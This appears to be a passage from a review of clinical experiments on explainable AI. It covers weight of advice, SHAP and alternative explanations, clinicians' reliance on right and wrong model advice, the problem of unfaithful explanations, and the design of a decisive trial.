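Suppose a doctor plans to order 2 units of blood for an operation, the model advises 6, and the doctor settles on 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0, and one who adopts it completely scores 1. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues point out in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that the value can also be negative, if the doctor moves away from the advice, or above 1, if the doctor overshoots it. It is undefined when the doctor's first answer equals the advice.

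Giving the advice more weight helps only if the advice is better than the doctor's first answer. If a doctor moves from 2 units to 5 after seeing the advice, the error falls from 4 units to 1 when the patient needs 6, but rises from 0 to 3 when the patient needs 2.

An explanation that makes doctors follow all advice more closely can still improve their decisions on average. Suppose that 6 units is right for a share p of such patients and 2 units is right for the rest. If doctors give the advice a weight of w, their average error is:

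4 × [p × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × w]

This falls as w rises if p is more than a half. So persuasion helps when the model is usually right, but a change unrelated to the explanation's content, such as a bolder typeface, might persuade doctors just as well. People hope that an explanation will make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less. Nicolson and colleagues define appropriate reliance as relying on the model when its estimate is better than one's own, and not relying on it when its estimate is worse.

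### Ordering blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They read short patient descriptions, made a decision, saw the model's advice and decided again. The advice was either the model's result alone, the result with SHAP values, or the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation.

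| | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, everyone | about 0.50 | about 0.61 | about 0.73 |
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Other departments | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
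| Trust score, everyone (higher is more trusting) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Usability score, everyone (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Faculty members, the most senior group, changed the most. They moved about a third of the way to the model's advice when they saw only its results, and nearly three quarters of the way when they also saw both kinds of explanation. The change among fellows was not statistically significant, but there were only nine of them, judging from the averages.

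The surgical departments were an exception. Their weight of advice hardly changed (p = 0.67), although their trust score rose from 25.05 to 30.90 (p < 0.001). Evidently, people can report much more trust in a system while giving its advice about the same weight.

The study measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, which don't show whether the explanations improved decisions. All four could have risen just as much if the advice had been poor, and the abstract mentions no deliberately wrong advice to test for this. It also mentions no test of whether the explanations were faithful to the model. The experiment is good evidence that a clinical interpretation persuades doctors, but not that the interpretation describes the model accurately.

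### Prescribing in intensive care

An older experiment found that explanations had almost no effect on prescribing beyond that of the advice itself. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested the AI Clinician, a program that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed both treatments for 4 practice cases and then 12 more, drawn from a set of 24 patients.

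Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. They saw either the patient's data alone or the data plus one of three additions: the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the program's suggested doses, or the suggested doses with a list of the five features that supposedly mattered most. Because different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, the researchers could measure how much each addition changed the average dose compared with the data alone.

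| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (p = 0.872) | 0.04 (p = 0.201) |
| Program's advice | 90 (p = 0.002) | 0.05 (p = 0.010) |
| Program's advice and five features | 85 (p = 0.007) | 0.05 (p = 0.002) |

The shifts measure size but not direction, so chance differences between groups of doctors also count towards them. This may be why 70 ml an hour is not significant. The comparison that matters here is between the last two rows, which are practically the same.

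On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the usefulness of the explanations at only 2.22, and senior doctors at 1.97. These ratings didn't correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, so Nagendran and colleagues doubt that self-reports are a valid way to assess explanations. They couldn't say whether the program's influence was good for patients, because there is no agreed correct dose for sepsis.

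Several doctors commented that the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. An implausible explanation can still be faithful, as with the negative weight on "compactness error" in the Wisconsin data, but the way these explanations are produced is a separate reason to doubt them. The AI Clinician assigns each patient to whichever of 750 groups has the closest average values, and suggests the same doses for everyone in a group. The explanation lists the five features on which the patient is closest to the group's average.

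Suppose there are only two groups and two standardised features. Group A averages 0 for both heart rate and lactate, and group B averages 0 for heart rate and 2 for lactate. A patient with a heart rate of 0 and a lactate of 1.4 belongs to group B, because the patient is 0.6 from group B's average and 1.4 from group A's. Only lactate affects the assignment, because the two groups have the same average heart rate. But the explanation would rank heart rate first, because the patient's heart rate exactly matches group B's average.

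A list like this describes how the patient is typical of the group, not why the program chose the dose, so the doctors may have been right to ignore it. Nagendran and colleagues suggest other reasons for the null result, including that the advice alone may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion. We can't learn from the experiment what effect a more faithful explanation would have had.

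### Two explanations of the same alarm

Rahman and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about the Brisbane model that predicts red flags. The model's explanations had already been tested technically on the hospital's records. The clinicians looked at a prototype screen for two patients whose deterioration the model had correctly predicted. For each patient, the screen showed the top three factors from each of two explanation methods.

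For the first patient, one method gave the top rank to the vital sign that later set off the alarm, and the other didn't list that sign. For the second, both methods listed it but ranked it differently. The clinicians didn't mind these differences much, as long as the alarm was accurate. One senior doctor said, "The fact they don't agree is not [an issue]", and explained that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Six of the 14 indicated that they trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

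This attitude could be sensible, because a nurse who goes to a patient after an alarm will check every vital sign, whichever one the screen listed first. Twelve of the clinicians described the explanations as a prompt to review the patient in a wider context. If the alarm is usually right, a poor explanation does them little harm.

The more worrying interpretation is that clinicians won't notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Twelve of the 14 linked their trust to whether the system's output fit their own thinking, and one senior doctor preferred an explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". This is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. These clinicians also saw two explanations side by side, whereas a hospital's screen would normally show only one, so its users wouldn't see when another method disagreed.

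The interviews can't show which interpretation is right, partly because nobody asked the clinicians to detect an unfaithful explanation. The explanation that named the coming trigger was also not necessarily the more faithful one. Both patients did deteriorate, so there was no false alarm that a convincing explanation could have made more believable. The first interpretation seems medically sensible for an alarm that only sends someone to the bedside. It is much harder to accept if the explanation also guides treatment, for example if staff give fluids because the screen lists low blood pressure as the cause when the patient's real problem is oxygen.

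### Which format do clinicians prefer?

Several recent studies compare SHAP and similar attributions with other kinds of explanation, and attributions usually do better. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Twelve ranked SHAP first. On average, participants ranked counterfactuals (changes to the patient's values that would change the prediction) second and anchors (if-then rules) last.

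Their reasons were that they liked the coloured bars and, for ten of them, that SHAP agreed with their own judgement of the case. At least one had to ask what a SHAP value was. One cardiologist would "factor this into medication dosing", although SHAP describes what changes the model's output, not what would help the patient. Six saw treatment suggestions in the counterfactuals, which risks the same mistake.

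Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, measured how explanations affected clinicians' judgement. Thirty-nine nurses and physicians looked at five high-risk patients and listed the five features they thought best indicated the danger. They then saw three explanations of a network's prediction, one at a time, and could revise the list after each.

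| Explanation | Increase in trust (−2 to +2) | Features re-ranked, on average | Features or conditions shown, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution (integrated gradients) | 0.54 | 0.81 | 5.6 |
| Counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.54 | 3.8 |
| Rule | 0.30 | 0.68 | 3.8 |

Brown and colleagues recommend attributions as the main type of explanation. But the attributions showed more features than the counterfactuals or the rules, because the researchers added any feature that appeared in either of those. The added features may account for some of the attributions' extra influence. The study also didn't measure whether the revised lists were better. Nearly half of the participants (18 of 39) wanted to see several types of explanation together.

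An explanation's format can matter more than the method that produced it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, another attribution method, among medical students and members of the public. People reported better understanding and more trust with Occlusion-1, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the researchers accounted for format, because it came largely from a preference for text over charts.

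Clinicians' preference for an explanation format is a poor reason to choose it if they also accept wrong predictions when they see it. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten hospital doctors in Pavia about a model that predicts whether a patient with COVID-19 needs a hospital bed. Each doctor saw ten real cases with explanations from SHAP, from a small decision tree and from a separate readable model. SHAP was again the favourite, with 72% of the choices among infectious disease specialists and 44% among emergency doctors.

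The researchers had chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and told the doctors that some would be. The doctors still agreed with 86% of all the predictions. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they must also have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72%.

The explanations may not account for all of that figure. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic, and many of these cases were probably borderline. The doctors also gave no answer before seeing the prediction, so nobody knows how many would have made the same decision without it.

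Bergomi and colleagues checked fidelity and reported that SHAP agreed with the model in all 50 cases. Such a check can hardly fail, because SHAP values add up to the model's output by design.

### When the advice is wrong

Studies outside medicine have mostly found that explanations encourage people to follow advice, whether good or bad. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), feature-based explanations increased reliance on the model both when it was right and when it was wrong, while showing similar examples did better. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI system together outperform either one alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%. But the explanations didn't help people tell good advice from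 bad. People overrode wrong advice slightly less often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), a difference that could be chance.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest clinical experiment on this question with named features. In it, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. The experiment combined right and wrong recommendations with several kinds of explanation, including a placebo stating only that the recommendation came from the patient's diagnosis codes. Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient, from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best. Without a recommendation, the clinicians' choices averaged 0.357.

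| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations explained by features produced the lowest score, 0.262, which was the only score significantly below 0.357. Wrong recommendations with no explanation scored 0.298, and the difference between the two was not significant. This is too little evidence to conclude that the features made wrong advice more convincing, so the safer conclusion is that they did not protect participants from it. Jacobs and colleagues wrote the recommendations themselves instead of taking them from a model, so there was no model for the explanations to be faithful to.

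Trials with medical images have produced similar results. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that a deliberately biased X-ray model cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that explanations that exposed the bias didn't restore it.

### Real and shuffled explanations of insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from China, comes closest to testing explanation quality. Eight clinicians set insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with a network's advice, and finally with the advice and an explanation. Their average error, measured against doses chosen by three specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The second drop was not significant, but their confidence rose at each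 step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10. The clinicians saw the same cases each time, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

In ten further cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanation with a faulty one by shuffling the features and their contributions. Experts confirmed that no item described a plausible situation. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior doctors. But the benefit score combines accuracy with confidence, so a doctor who noticed that the explanation was nonsense and sensibly became less sure of the dose could have lowered the score.

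The "good" explanations are also a problem, because the researchers had adjusted them to agree with medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch fell from 6 units to 3, and their blood sugar after lunch then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. In the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose. Experts objected that it should raise the dose, so the researchers added a constraint that made the effect positive in the explanation.

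The constraint changed the explanation but not the network. If the network really did lower the dose for this reason, the original explanation had exposed a dangerous fault that the corrected one hid. So He and colleagues were comparing plausible explanations with implausible ones, and their experiment doesn't show whether faithful explanations lead to better decisions than unfaithful ones.

### The trial that is still missing

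A decisive trial would pair both right and wrong advice with both faithful and unfaithful explanations, then score the resulting decisions. We found no trial that does all of this with named features. Jacobs and colleagues varied the advice, but there was no model for the explanations to be faithful to. He and colleagues varied the explanation but did not separately vary whether the advice was right.

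Here are invented results for such a trial, with a third group that sees no explanation. The first two rows give the weight of advice. The last row gives the average error in units of blood, assuming that the advice is always 4 units from the doctor's first answer, that it is right three times in four, and that the first answer is right the rest of the time.

| | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
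|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong advice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average error | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

In this example, only the faithful explanations help doctors reject wrong advice. The unfaithful ones only persuade doctors to follow the advice, but they still reduce the average error from 1.8 to 1.6 because most of the advice is right. A trial that reported only the average would make them look useful, so researchers have to report the results for right and wrong advice separately.

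The details of the design matter a good deal:

1. The task needs a correct answer, either from a known outcome or from specialists who decide in advance. Sepsis doses would not do.
2. The model should be a readable one, such as an additive model, so that the researchers don't have to trust an explainer.
3. Wrong advice should come from the model's own mistakes. Take a pneumonia patient with asthma whom the model considers safe to send home. A faithful explanation lists asthma as a reason for the low risk, and a doctor can object to that. With invented advice, there would be no real reason for an explanation to reveal.
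4. The unfaithful explanation has to be just as plausible. For the same patient, it might leave out asthma and credit normal blood pressure. Other clinicians, who don't take part in the trial, can rate both sets of explanations to confirm that they seem equally reasonable.
5. Doctors should give a first answer before they see the advice. Otherwise nobody can calculate the weight of advice, or tell agreement from influence.

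The trial would also need far more people than most of these studies had. In the blood-ordering experiment, the weight of advice typically had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across clinicians. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two separate groups, researchers would need roughly 16 × 0.3² / 0.1² = 144 clinicians in each. Showing every clinician all the conditions, with different patients in each, would reduce that number.
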